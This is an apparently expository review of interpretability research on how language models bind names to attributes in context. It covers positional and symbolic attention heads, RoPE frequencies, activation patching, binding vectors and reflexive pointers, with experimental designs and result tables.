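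Behavior was mostly symbolic when the question was about the first fact, and gradually became more positional as the fact in question moved toward the end of the list. Some of this shift may come from heads that always favor recent tokens. The last fact comes just before the question, so these heads would attend to it anyway and keep attending to the same place after a swap. Whatever the cause, a single label for a head would be misleading if it came from questions about only one place in the list.

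### RoPE frequencies

RoPE rotates each pair of dimensions at a speed called the pair's frequency. A head in gemma-2-2b-it has 256 dimensions, or 128 pairs. The fastest pair rotates by about one radian per token and completes a turn in roughly six tokens, while the slowest needs about 60,000. Over a 1,500-token prompt, the slowest pair rotates by only about nine degrees, so its term in the head's score depends almost entirely on the query and key vectors rather than on the distance between the tokens. A faster pair's term differs clearly between neighboring distances, which makes the pair suitable for attending to a particular position.

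Barbero and colleagues had already found this split in some heads of Gemma 7B. As Urrutia and colleagues summarize the work, the model relied mostly on low frequencies, which seemed to carry semantic information, but certain heads used high frequencies for stable positional patterns, such as attending to the current token or the one before it. Barbero and colleagues also proved that a head can learn such patterns with RoPE but not without a position encoding. In very long texts, even the low-frequency pairs rotate far enough to disturb a match on meaning. The researchers therefore removed the lowest frequencies, and performance improved when they kept the highest 75 percent.

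Urrutia and colleagues extended the analysis to every head by treating each pair of dimensions as a tiny head with its own positional and symbolic scores. Pairs with low frequencies scored as symbolic, and pairs with moderately high frequencies scored as positional. Some of the pairs with the very highest frequencies scored high on both, which Urrutia and colleagues attribute to nearly uniform attention.

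Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because the angle of a pair that turns nine degrees over the whole prompt barely differs between slots, so the pair would score as symbolic in almost any model. The near-uniform result at the top may also come from the averaging. A fact such as "Alice likes the color Red" has about six tokens, close to a full turn of the fastest pair, so the ups and downs within a block largely cancel.

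Seeing which frequencies a head relies on is more informative. In the first head of layer 12, the key vectors were largest in the slowest pairs, but some of their length was spread over intermediate frequencies. Urrutia and colleagues use this to explain why the complete head scored fairly high on both measures. However, the separate scores don't measure how much each pair contributes to the head's attention, because the pairs' terms are added before the softmax, and the weights that each would produce on its own do not add up to the head's weights.

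### Training heads with chosen frequencies

To find out whether frequency limits what a head can do, Urrutia and colleagues trained small models with one layer, one head and a single frequency. Each input had 32 tokens and a query, and the frequencies ranged from zero to one full turn over the whole sequence. They used two tasks:

- In the index task, the query is a number and the model must return the symbol in that slot. They proved that a one-layer model whose head acts symbolically can't solve it, because its output stays the same when the symbols trade places.
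- In the retrieval task, the input is a list of symbols paired with numbers, the query is one of the symbols, and the model must return the matching pair. A simple head that acts positionally can't solve this task, because it keeps attending to the same slot after the matching pair has moved.

The trained models failed the index task when the frequency was too low and did worse on the retrieval task when it was too high. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the work, describes the relation between frequency and performance as causal. The claim is reasonable for these small models, since the researchers set the frequency. They did not alter the frequencies of Gemma or the other large models.

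When the frequency was too low, accuracy on the index task was higher if the answer was at either end of the list than if it was in the middle. A head that solves the task by position gives slot $i$ a score of $\cos(\theta(j - i))$ when the answer is in slot $j$. With five slots and $\theta = \pi/5$, an answer in the first slot gets an attention weight of 0.36, but an answer in the third gets only 0.27, because the slots on both sides of it also have high scores.

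When the frequency was too high, accuracy on the retrieval task had the opposite shape. The rotation disturbs the match by an amount that depends on distance. The query can fully compensate at only one distance, and compensating for the middle of the list leaves the smallest overall error.

Urrutia and colleagues also trained models on what they call partial induction, which means returning the last occurrence of a repeated symbol. They had proved that this task needs both positional and symbolic information. Models with one frequency failed, but models with a second frequency fixed at zero succeeded as long as the other was not too high. Training can therefore find a head that uses both kinds of information, so intermediate scores in a large model may come from heads that combine the two rather than from noise.

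### How the two kinds of head emerge in training

Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, tracked how the scores changed during training. They trained a 12-layer RoPE model with one head per layer on two tasks that require up to four steps, or hops.

In the number task, each number is the distance back to the next stop, in tokens. In "p q r 2 1", the final 1 leads one token back to the 2, which leads two tokens back to the answer, "q". In the letter task, the second letter of each pair matches the first letter of the next stop. In "c4 b7 gc hg", the last pair leads to "gc", which leads to the answer, "c4". The researchers trained one model for each task using 480,000 sequences of 17 tokens, and set aside a tenth of the sequences for validation and testing.

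At the start of training, both scores were high in every layer, because random weights give nearly uniform attention. The heads then separated. By the time accuracy reached its maximum, the heads had become what the researchers call pure, with one score high and the other low. The letter task produced only symbolic heads. The number task produced positional heads in the early layers, which followed the numbers, and symbolic heads in the later layers, which passed the answer on. (The researchers call this last operation "Reflexive", but it simply preserves the current token and has nothing to do with reflexive pointers.)

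The frequencies matched these roles. In the number-task model, the average frequency, weighted by each frequency's contribution, was between 0.87 and 1 radian per token in the first four layers and about 0.005 in the last seven. In the letter-task model, it stayed below 0.09 in every layer.

The number-task model learned one-hop problems first, then two-, three- and four-hop problems as more positional heads emerged. The letter-task model learned all four types at nearly the same time, when the last symbolic head it needed appeared in layer 11. The timing of the heads' appearance is a plausible explanation for this difference, but the evidence comes from one training run per task, and the researchers did not disable the heads to see whether accuracy fell.

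The amount of training data can also determine which kind of attention fits best. In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues analyzed a single attention layer that learns to imitate a target with both positional and semantic parts, where "semantic" means that attention depends on the tokens' content. The training loss has a positional minimum and a semantic minimum. The positional minimum is lower until the number of samples per embedding dimension passes a critical value, after which the semantic minimum is lower. The switch generally requires more data when the target is more positional.

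The switch happens as the dataset grows, not during a single training run. Cui and colleagues had to start training near one of the two minima to reach it reliably. From random starting points, the model could end up in either one or get stuck elsewhere. Their layer uses the same matrix for queries and keys, and their data are random vectors rather than text. The result therefore supports the claim that both solutions can coexist more than it predicts what a language model will learn.

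### Longer sequences

If positional heads and symbolic heads solve similar tasks in different ways, they may also fail in different ways. Urrutia and colleagues compared them by the gap between the highest score and the second highest, which they call the discrepancy. When the gap is close to zero, the head can't single out the right token. For a simple positional head with RoPE angle $\theta$ and an input of $n$ tokens, they proved that the gap is at most

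$$\min\left(1 - \cos\theta,\ \frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}\right)$$

The second limit arises because each extra token adds another angle on a circle. With more than $n$ angles, two must be within $2\pi/n$ of each other, so the head has trouble telling the corresponding distances apart. For a simple symbolic head that distinguishes $A$ letters, the limit is $1 - \cos(2\pi/A - n\theta)$, which shrinks slowly when $\theta$ is small and stays constant when $\theta$ is zero.

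With eight letters and the angles from each trained model's second layer, the positional limit falls from 0.068 at 17 tokens to 0.002 at 100, while the symbolic limit falls only from 0.26 to 0.13.

The prediction was tested by adding tokens at the start of the sequence, before the part that contained the answer, without changing the path to the answer. The letter-task model kept more than 90 percent accuracy up to a length of 850, while the number-task model almost completely failed on longer sequences.

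The theory predicts which model does better, but not how well it does. With the same angles, the symbolic limit reaches zero at about 291 tokens, yet the letter-task model was accurate at almost three times that length. The limit describes a head with one frequency, but the trained heads have many, some slower than the average used in the calculation.

The researchers also gave one-hop versions of both tasks to three commercial models with reasoning turned off. The table shows the proportion of correct answers.

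| Length | GPT 5.4, number | GPT 5.4, letter | GPT 5.5, number | GPT 5.5, letter | Claude Sonnet 3.7, number | Claude Sonnet 3.7, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 32 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| 300 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

The gap is large, but the selection of models favored the letter task. Models had to score at least 85 percent on the letter task at length 16 to be included, but had no such requirement for the number task. GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 were already poor at the number task with 12 tokens, so length can't be the whole explanation. The experiment also recorded only the models' answers, not their attention, so a model that lost count for a reason unrelated to positional heads would have given the same results.

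## Editing positions and binding vectors directly

Swapping two facts in the text changes both their token positions and their object indices. An experimenter can change one without the other by editing the model's activations instead of the text. Feng and Steinhardt changed the position the model uses for a token in some experiments and the binding vector at a token in others.

### Moving a token without changing the text

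RoPE makes the position edit possible because it acts only on the queries and keys inside each head, never on the residual stream. The rotated key at token $n$ is

$$R_n W_K x_n$$

If the experimenter replaces $R_n$ with $R_{n^*}$, the head scores the same vector as if it stood at token $n^*$. The edit takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the list and save the residual stream at every token, at every layer.
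2. Assign new positions to the tokens that are to move.
3. Run the model on the question. The heads compute keys and values from the saved vectors as usual, but rotate the keys for the new positions.
4. Compare the probabilities of the possible answers with those from a run without the edit.

If the software has stored keys that are already rotated, rotating them by a further $n^* - n$ steps has the same effect.

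In our prompt, "jam" is at token 7 and "pie" is at token 11. Swapping their positions puts "jam" six places before the question mark instead of ten, although the text hasn't changed and Joe's fact is still second. We can also give two tokens the same position, which no text could produce. The method doesn't work for learned position vectors, because the model adds those to the residual stream at the start.

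The saved vectors stay frozen, so the tokens in the list don't attend to one another again. The edit therefore changes only how the model uses the list when it processes the question, not how it built its representation of the list.

### Swapping activations between contexts

Feng and Steinhardt ran their main test, the capitals task, mostly on LLaMA-30B. A typical context states that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model must name the city where one of them lives. Every name and country is a single token, so the template always puts them at the same positions.

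If the vectors at a name or country encode only the word and a binding ID, it should be possible to replace them with the vectors of another word from the same position in a different context. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability. For example, the other context might begin with Carol, who lives in the capital of Italy.

| Vectors replaced | Question about | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
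| None | Alice | Paris |
| "France" by "Italy" | Alice | Rome |
| "Alice" by "Carol" | Carol | Paris |
| Both | Carol | Rome |
| Both | Alice | No preference |

The mean log probabilities over 100 contexts followed this pattern. With both sets of vectors replaced, the model gave the cities roughly equal probabilities when asked about the missing person.

The third row is evidence against lexical matching. If the vectors at "France" had contained the name "Alice", a question about Carol would not have matched them. The replacement also works even though the vectors at "Alice" can't contain "France", which comes later in the text. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) explains that an earlier token can still carry an address, which a later token associates with the new information. "Alice" may therefore play a part in retrieval even if a probe doesn't find the country there.

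However, factorizability is not evidence against positional matching. Carol's vectors are in the same positions as Alice's were, at the same distance from "France", so a model that matched by position would give the same answers.

### Moving two names past each other

To test position, Feng and Steinhardt moved the two names past each other one step at a time, then did the same with the countries. In our prompt, this would mean moving "Joe" and "Pete" from token positions 5 and 9 to 6 and 8, then to 7 and 7, 8 and 6, and finally 9 and 5.

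Moving the names hardly changed the log probabilities. Moving the countries changed them slightly, with a country's capital gradually becoming more likely as the country moved later in the text, whichever person the question was about. If position alone bound each person to a country, exchanging the names' positions would have completely reversed the answers, and the model would have placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

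Feng and Steinhardt treat this drift as a bias rather than as part of the binding. Comparing the results for both questions distinguishes the two. Suppose the log probability of "Paris" is 2 higher than that of "Bangkok" when the question is about Alice, and 2 lower when it is about Bob. "France" is then moved later and "Thailand" earlier.

| Effect of the move | Lead of "Paris", question about Alice | Lead of "Paris", question about Bob | Difference |
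|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | −2.0 | 4.0 |
| Drift only | 2.6 | −1.4 | 4.0 |
| Complete reversal | −2.0 | 2.0 | −4.0 |

Drift raises both leads by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at 4. An experimenter who asked only about Alice could mistake the drift for stronger binding. Feng and Steinhardt correct for drift by subtracting each answer's median log probability across all questions before scoring accuracy. They also suggest giving every country the same position.

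They think the drift may arise because RoPE favors nearby tokens, but Barbero and colleagues showed that RoPE does so only under special conditions, so the cause is uncertain. A bias that is harmless with two countries could change the answer in a long list, where the positions differ much more.

### Exchanging the binding vectors

The other edit leaves positions alone and changes the binding ID. If the ID is a vector added to the word's own, the activation at country $a$ in pair $k$ is

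$$f(a) + b_k$$

Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations at the second country over many contexts and subtracted the average at the first. Because the countries were chosen at random, the $f$ terms cancel, leaving $b_2 - b_1$. Adding this difference to the first country's activations and subtracting it from the second's should swap their IDs without changing the words. They estimated a separate difference for the names the same way, using 500 samples for each difference.

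The table shows accuracy, counting the original pairing as correct.

| Edit | First person | Second person | First person, random vector | Second person, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | | |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Names only | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Names and countries | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Accuracy near zero means that the pairing has reversed. If an edit only destroyed the binding information, the model would have to guess between two cities, and accuracy would fall to about 0.5. Exchanging the IDs at both the names and the countries restores the original pairing, so the single edits can't have worked by damaging the model. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

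A model can use binding vectors that it didn't produce itself. In LLaMA-13B, Feng and Steinhardt gave both pairs the same ID, which reduced accuracy to chance, and then added various combinations of binding vectors. Accuracy recovered when the two pairs' vectors were far enough apart and stayed near chance when they were close together. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that certain attention heads compare the vectors, but did not test individual heads. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt later used binding information to read statements such as "Greg is a nurse" out of a model's activations (*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, 2024).

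Vectors from one task often worked in another. Feng and Steinhardt erased the IDs in a capitals task with three people and then added vectors from other tasks. The last column shows a typical probability for the correct answer, converted from its mean log probability.

| Source of the vectors | Accuracy | Mean log probability | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 0.88 | −1.01 | 0.36 |
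| Capitals, all names before all countries | 0.87 | −1.07 | 0.34 |
| Foods | 0.80 | −1.21 | 0.30 |
| Colored shapes | 0.71 | −1.18 | 0.31 |
| Short biographies | 0.47 | −1.64 | 0.19 |
| Nothing added | 0.30 | −1.86 | 0.16 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 | −2.15 | 0.12 |

The second row comes from sentences such as "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively." Both pairs are in the same sentence, so the ID can't just label the sentence. But the transfer doesn't show that the vectors encode order, since any valid IDs that differ enough would restore accuracy.

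### A binding vector can still encode order

The position edit and the binding edit rule out different hypotheses. The table shows the predicted answers after swapping either the countries' RoPE positions or their average binding vectors.

| Match on | RoPE positions exchanged | Binding vectors exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, through RoPE | Reversed | Unchanged |
| Absolute position written by earlier layers | Unchanged | Reversed |
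| Object index | Unchanged | Reversed |
| Binding ID, assigned in order | Unchanged | Reversed |
| Name stored at the country | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Apart from the small drift, Feng and Steinhardt observed the "unchanged" outcome for the first edit and the "reversed" outcome for the second. So in this task, neither RoPE distance nor a stored name can be the main link between a person and a country. The other three hypotheses remain possible. If an early layer has already written "second" into the vector at "Thailand", rotating the key for a different position doesn't change that information, so independence from RoPE position is not evidence against an object index.

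The averaged vectors work, which suggests that order matters. If the model assigned labels at random in each context, the differences would average out to almost nothing and the edit would fail. The first pair must therefore get a similar vector every time. But in a fixed template the first country is always at the same token position, so the vector could come from that position, a count of pairs or a count of sentences. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui object in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that Feng and Steinhardt did not isolate the ordering ID that determines the binding.

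Zhou showed that a vector can work in new contexts and still encode order. He averaged the change in the residual stream at the last token when a question switched from one fact to another, for example from the first to the second. He then added this average in new contexts with four facts, different names and an unchanged question. The table shows how often the model gave the answer from the fact at the intended place. For the upper limit, he used the model's own change in that context instead of the average.

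| Model | Average from other contexts | Random vector | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.1% | at most 0.01% | 96.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53.9% | at most 0.01% | 96.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.2% | at most 0.01% | 91.9% |

The gap between the first and last columns shows that an average captures only part of what the model uses, especially in Llama. The gap could come from features of each context that averaging removes, so it doesn't show that the model uses a mechanism other than order. Later experiments with filler and different kinds of facts are needed to establish which items the order is counted over.

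### Editing the binding ID at the question

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, made a similar edit in small transformers that they trained from scratch. Each input had two pairs and a question, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct answer is "tall". They averaged the last token's residual stream over questions about the first pair, and separately over questions about the second. To edit a question about the first pair, they subtracted the first average and added the second at every layer.

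They estimated the averages from half of the entities and tested the edit on the other half, so the vectors could not depend on the names in the test. In the standard transformer, the edit switched the answer to the other pair's attribute in 100 percent of cases.

This flip rate depended on the training data. It was 23 percent with a vocabulary of five and at or near 100 percent with all larger vocabularies. It fell to 44 percent when every token in training could serve only as an entity or only as an attribute. The 44 percent is hard to interpret, because Li and Webb's method for such models measures flips on prompts that reverse these roles. A model that can't answer those prompts may have a low flip rate even if it uses binding IDs on ordinary prompts.

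A further test gives better evidence about what the vector encodes. Li and Webb used two prompts, "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice" and "Bob tall Alice friendly Alice", which have the same question and correct answer but put Alice's pair in different positions. They copied the output of individual heads at the last token from the first prompt into the second. Two heads in the first layer had the strongest effect, pushing the answer from "friendly" toward "tall", which is in the second prompt's first pair. If these heads had passed on a name or a pointer to "friendly", the answer would not have changed, so they must have passed on the position of Alice's pair.

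Li and Webb's results support the claim that a vector can select a pair independently of the names in it. They also make it less likely that the ID is an arbitrary label, because in their models it encodes the pair's place. But every input has five tokens, so the first pair is always at tokens 1 and 2, and the model has learned absolute position vectors. The edit therefore can't separate object index from token position, and they did not test whether the binding survives a change of position.

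The 100 percent flip rate is also weaker evidence than it seems. With only two pairs, any edit that drives the model away from one attribute is likely to produce the other, which is why Zhou used four facts. Li and Webb report no random-vector control for this edit. Some of their models had low flip rates, so the procedure doesn't flip every network automatically, but those models had different vectors. A network without attention also reached 100 percent, so a successful flip alone can't show that an attention head matched a query with a key. To show that, the experimenter has to edit the queries and keys inside a head, as Lee and colleagues did.

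### Choosing layers, distances and controls

The safest first test on the list is to edit a token's activations at every layer and freeze the rest of the list, as Feng and Steinhardt did. The question's tokens can read the list at many layers, so an edit at one layer may fail because the model reads the original information at another. Once the full edit works, the experimenter can narrow the range of layers to find where it matters.

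At the last token, a narrower edit is better. Gur-Arieh and colleagues located retrieval in only three layers, and Zhou edited a single block in each model (20 in Qwen, 22 in Gemma and 15 in Llama). He chose these blocks before the test, using separate sets of words, so the choice could not inflate the results. If an experimenter adds the same vector at several layers of a running model, the residual stream carries each addition forward and the total edit grows from layer to layer. Overwriting the activations with fixed values avoids this buildup.

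The edit must also cover every token that holds the information. Feng and Steinhardt found binding information at both the name and the token right after it, so they edited the two together. In the biography task, where each attribute was about a sentence long, replacing only its first token didn't work.

For position edits, exchanging two items is safer than moving one far away. Since the list is frozen, only the distances between its tokens and the question's matter. An exchange keeps the distances from the original prompt but assigns them to different vectors. No token in the list should get a position after the question, because the causal mask kept such distances out of training. Moving the items in small steps also helps, since a sudden collapse at one step suggests an unusual distance rather than a change in binding.

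A position edit that changes nothing may have failed to reach the model, so the experiment needs a positive control. One option is a head known to attend to the previous token. At "What", token 13 of our prompt, such a head attends to the full stop at token 12. If the experimenter swaps the positions of the full stop and "pie", the head's attention should move to "pie". In Feng and Steinhardt's experiment, the drift for countries is an accidental control, because it shows that the new positions did affect the model. Shifting every token, including the question, by the same number of places checks for coding errors, because all distances stay the same and the output should not change apart from rounding.

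For a binding edit, using a random vector of the same length tests whether the direction matters, and swapping the IDs at both the names and the countries tests whether the model still works after the edit. When replacing the whole state at the last token, the best control is a state from another context whose question is about a fact at the same place as in the original. Zhou's models gave the answer at the intended new place in 80.9, 72.0 and 51.3 percent of cases when the other context's question was about that place, compared with 1.7, 13.9 and 6.1 percent when its question was the same as the original one.

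## Building prompt pairs on which the hypotheses disagree

Replacing the whole residual stream at the last token takes only two prompts, rather than the hundreds needed to estimate a binding vector, but the two must be chosen carefully. When only the question changes, as in the earlier swap from Joe to Pete, the name, the index and a pointer all lead to the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed both the list and the question so that each signal leads to a different answer.

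### One patch, four possible answers

Their example has four pairs:

| | Original | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| First fact | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Second fact | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third fact | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Fourth fact | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

The experimenter copies the last token's residual stream from the counterfactual run into the original run after a chosen layer. The model then applies the copied state to its original list, and the answer depends on which signal the later layers use:

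- If they use the object index, the answer is "jam". Ann's fact is second in the counterfactual, and the second food in the original is "jam".
- If they use the name, the answer is "ale", because Ann loves ale in the original.
- If they use a reflexive pointer, the answer is "pie". The pointer leads to that word, which the original list contains in its third fact.
- If the patch has no effect, the answer is still "tea".

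The same recipe works for any list of four or more facts. It uses four different places in the original list: one for the index to select, one for the name, one for the pointer and one for the original question (places 2, 1, 3 and 4 in the example). In the counterfactual list, the index's place holds the person from the name's place and the food from the pointer's place, which in the example gives "Ann loves pie" as the second fact. The other names and foods fill the remaining places in any order, and the new question is about the person in the new pair.

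The four places should vary from pair to pair. If the index always selected the second fact, an experimenter could confuse matching by index with a general preference for early facts. Across their pairs, Gur-Arieh and colleagues let each signal point to every place in the list.

A list of two facts is too short for this design. *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger) describes an earlier experiment by Prakash and colleagues in which the original prompt was "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam" and the counterfactual was "Joe loves tea, Ann loves pie". Both prompts asked what Ann loves. After the patch the model answered "jam", as the index hypothesis predicts. But a match on Ann's name would have given "ale", which is also the answer if the patch does nothing, and a pointer to "pie" could not have worked because the original doesn't contain that word. The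 experiment could therefore confirm matching by index but could not detect matching by name or by pointer. Models also turned out to rely on the index most for the first and last facts in a list, and a list of two has no others.

Even the four-pair design cannot separate some hypotheses. "Jam" is token 7 of the original, "pie" is token 7 of the counterfactual, and both prompts have 21 tokens, so absolute position, relative distance and an ordered binding ID all predict "jam" too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues got the same results when they picked one of 12 phrasings at random for each fact, such as "is stored in" or "ended up in". Phrasings of different lengths make a match on exact token position less likely, but a dedicated test has to vary the length of the facts on purpose.

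### Which layer to patch

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried every layer and chose the last one at which the patch did not carry over the counterfactual answer itself. In gemma-2-2b-it, this was layer 18. The right layer differed between models but was the same for all tasks within a model, so an experimenter can find it on one task and reuse it on others.

A layer or two later, the patch mostly copied the finished answer. Patching there with the pair above would usually produce "pie" no matter which mechanism had retrieved it, and an experimenter would conclude that the model relies almost entirely on reflexive pointers.

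### Results for lists of 20 facts

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote ten tasks. They ran two on all nine models and all ten on gemma-2-2b-it and qwen2.5-7b-it. In nine of the tasks, each fact links three things, as in "John performed rock music on the piano", and the question mentions two of them and asks for the third. The main experiments used lists of 20 such facts.

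The index almost completely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last fact, but it accounted for only about 20 percent of answers in the middle of the list. This U-shaped pattern appeared in all nine models, although in the Qwen family the index became more effective as the models got larger.

The 20 percent figure understates the index's influence because it counts only exact hits. Many of the other answers matched none of the predictions, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that these clustered around the place the index pointed to. For example, a patched index of 10 might produce the ninth or eleventh item. The model seems to represent places in the middle of a long list only approximately. Probes support this, since they could identify the first and last places but confused the ones in between, more so in longer lists.

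Reliance on the index fell as the lists grew from three facts to 20, while accuracy on the task stayed above 98 percent. Accuracy alone would therefore not have shown that the mechanism had changed. Padding the shorter lists with filler changed the results only slightly, so the number of facts mattered more than the length of the text.

In these pairs the index, name and pointer disagree, so the patch shows which is strongest. In an ordinary prompt they agree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this case by making the index point to the same fact as the name or the pointer, and the model consistently chose that fact. A middle index that is too imprecise to select the right fact on its own can still work together with a more precise signal.

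### Why the order within a fact matters

In the middle of the list, the sharper signal depended on where the target (the word that answers the question) appeared in its fact. The models mainly matched on the words in the question when the target came last, mainly used the pointer when it came first, and used both when it was in the middle of the fact.

We would expect this from the causal mask. The model can find the last word of a fact by name, but it needs a pointer to find the first word, which comes before the words that the question mentions. A target in the middle of its fact has one question word before it and one after it, so both mechanisms could work.

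The experimenter should therefore build pairs for both directions. In the reverse version of the example, the original question is "Who loves tea?" and the counterfactual is "Ann loves jam. Pete loves ale. Joe loves pie. Tim loves tea. Who loves ale?"

| Signal that the later layers use | "What does Tim love?" | "Who loves tea?" |
|---|---|---|
| Object index (second) | jam | Joe |
| Word in the counterfactual question | ale | Ann |
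| Reflexive pointer | pie | Pete |
| None from the patch | tea | Tim |

The reverse version also contains a negative control. The causal mask rules out a direct match between "ale" in the question and "Ann" in the list, so if "Ann" came up often, something would be wrong with the design or with the account of the mechanism.

### Separating the pointer from the answer

Unlike the other predictions, the pointer's prediction is always the correct answer to the counterfactual question, so a result that matches it is ambiguous. If the patched model answers "Pete", the copied state may have contained a pointer to Pete, or the model may already have retrieved "Pete" before the patch, which then copied only the answer.

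To tell these apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a counterfactual answer that does not occur in the original. In our reverse example, the second fact of the counterfactual would become "Max loves ale". Copying a finished answer would make the model output "Max", because a finished answer does not depend on the list. Copying a pointer to "Max" should make the model output something else, because "Max" is not in the original list.

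They ran this control on gemma-2-2b-it with questions whose target comes first. At the chosen layer, the model did not produce the missing word, although it had often produced the pointer's word when the original list contained it. One layer later, it did produce the missing word. This later result is needed to rule out the possibility that the model suppresses any answer absent from its context, which would have blocked the missing word at both layers.

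Blocking attention from the last token to the pointer's target in the original list confirmed the result without changing the prompts. At the chosen layer, blocking prevented the model from giving that target as its answer. At the next layer it made no difference, because the copied state already contained the answer.

The control shows that the model has to find the word in the context, but not what the pointer contains. The pointer can't encode Pete's position, because it came from a counterfactual in which his fact was second and still led the model to him in the third fact of the original. It might only encode the identity of the word "Pete", in a form that a later head can use for the lookup but that doesn't yet make the model output the word. In that case the head would be matching a word with itself, and "pointer" would describe the signal's role in the model's procedure rather than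 a separate kind of content.

Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) used the same patching design in *Seeing to Generalize*. Their method can label a late layer "reflexive" merely because the answer is already stored there, so they identify the binding mechanism by the first layer at which patching has a clear effect. An experimenter can also use the absent-answer pairs to choose the layer, since with ordinary pairs patching gives the same result whether the model follows a pointer or copies a stored answer.

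### A formula for the mixture

To measure how the signals combine, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula to the patched model's output. Let $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ be the places in the original list that the index, the lexical match and the reflexive pointer select. The formula gives the target word in fact $i$ a score of

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

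and a softmax over the facts turns the scores into probabilities. The first term is a bell curve centered on the index. Its width varies with the place in the list:

$$\sigma = \alpha\left(\frac{i_P}{n}\right)^2 + \beta\,\frac{i_P}{n} + \gamma$$

where $n$ is the number of facts. The other two terms each add a fixed amount to a single word, and that amount can differ from place to place. For 20 facts, the formula has 44 adjustable numbers.

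The bell curve reproduces the U-shape because a wider curve also has a lower peak. Suppose $w_{\text{pos}}$ is 10 and the lexical weight is always 3, and ignore the pointer.

| Index points to | Name points to | Width $\sigma$ | Peak of the index term | Probability at the index | Probability at the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Fact 10 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Fact 10 | Fact 16 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.46 |

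Both rows use the same weights. In the second row, the index term is too spread out to compete with the name, and about half of the probability falls on other facts, especially those near the tenth.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues made 150 patches for each of the 8,000 combinations of the three places and averaged the probabilities within each combination. They fitted the formula to 70 percent of the combinations and split the rest between validation and testing. They measured fit as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so identical distributions score 1 and distributions with no outcome in common score 0. The table shows the fit for gemma-2-2b-it on the music task, by the target's place within its fact.

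| Terms in the formula | Target first | Target in the middle | Target last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index, name and pointer | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Index and pointer | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Index and name | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Name and pointer | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Index | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Name | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Pointer | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Index, exact place only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
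| Uniform guess | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The complete formula averages 0.95. As expected given the causal mask, leaving out the name hardly matters when the target comes first, and leaving out the pointer hardly matters when the target comes last.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues contrast the 0.95 with an average of 0.44 for what they call the prevailing view, which puts all the probability on the exact place that the index selects. The index can still be informative even though this score is below the 0.50 for a uniform guess, because the measure gives very low scores to confident mistakes. If the model put all its probability on one of 20 words, a prediction that put everything on a different word would score 0, while a uniform guess would score about 0.15. When the prediction is spread in a bell curve around the selected place, the index alone averages 0.76. Much of the improvement from 0.44 to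 0.95 therefore comes from allowing the index to be imprecise, and the rest comes from adding the other two signals.

The comparison also varies between models. In qwen2.5-7b-it, the exact index scored 0.55 on the music task, about the same as a uniform guess at 0.56, while the bell curve alone averaged 0.83. The complete formula still did better, at 0.93, so the mixture isn't unique to Gemma, but the index explains more of Qwen's behavior than of Gemma's.

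The formula doesn't account for how the signals affected each other in the experiments by Gur-Arieh and colleagues. When the name pointed close to the place selected by the index, the name's effect became stronger and the index's effect became weaker. When the name pointed close to the pointer's place, the name's effect became weaker. A sum of separate terms can explain why a word supported by two signals gets a higher score, but not why one signal would weaken another. The researchers also averaged over 150 patches before fitting, so the fit of 0.95 describes the mixture across prompts and doesn't show that each answer is a compromise.

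### Filler between the facts

Real documents rarely list facts one after another. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore put increasing amounts of filler between the facts in the boxes task, where the model must name the box that holds an object, and repeated the patches on gemma-2-2b-it. The results hardly changed as the text grew to ten times its original length.

With still more filler, up to 500 tokens between facts, the name match weakened, and the index strengthened slightly but became less precise. At 10,000 tokens of padding, the index carried almost no usable information about the first half of the list except for the first fact, but it remained stronger in the second half.

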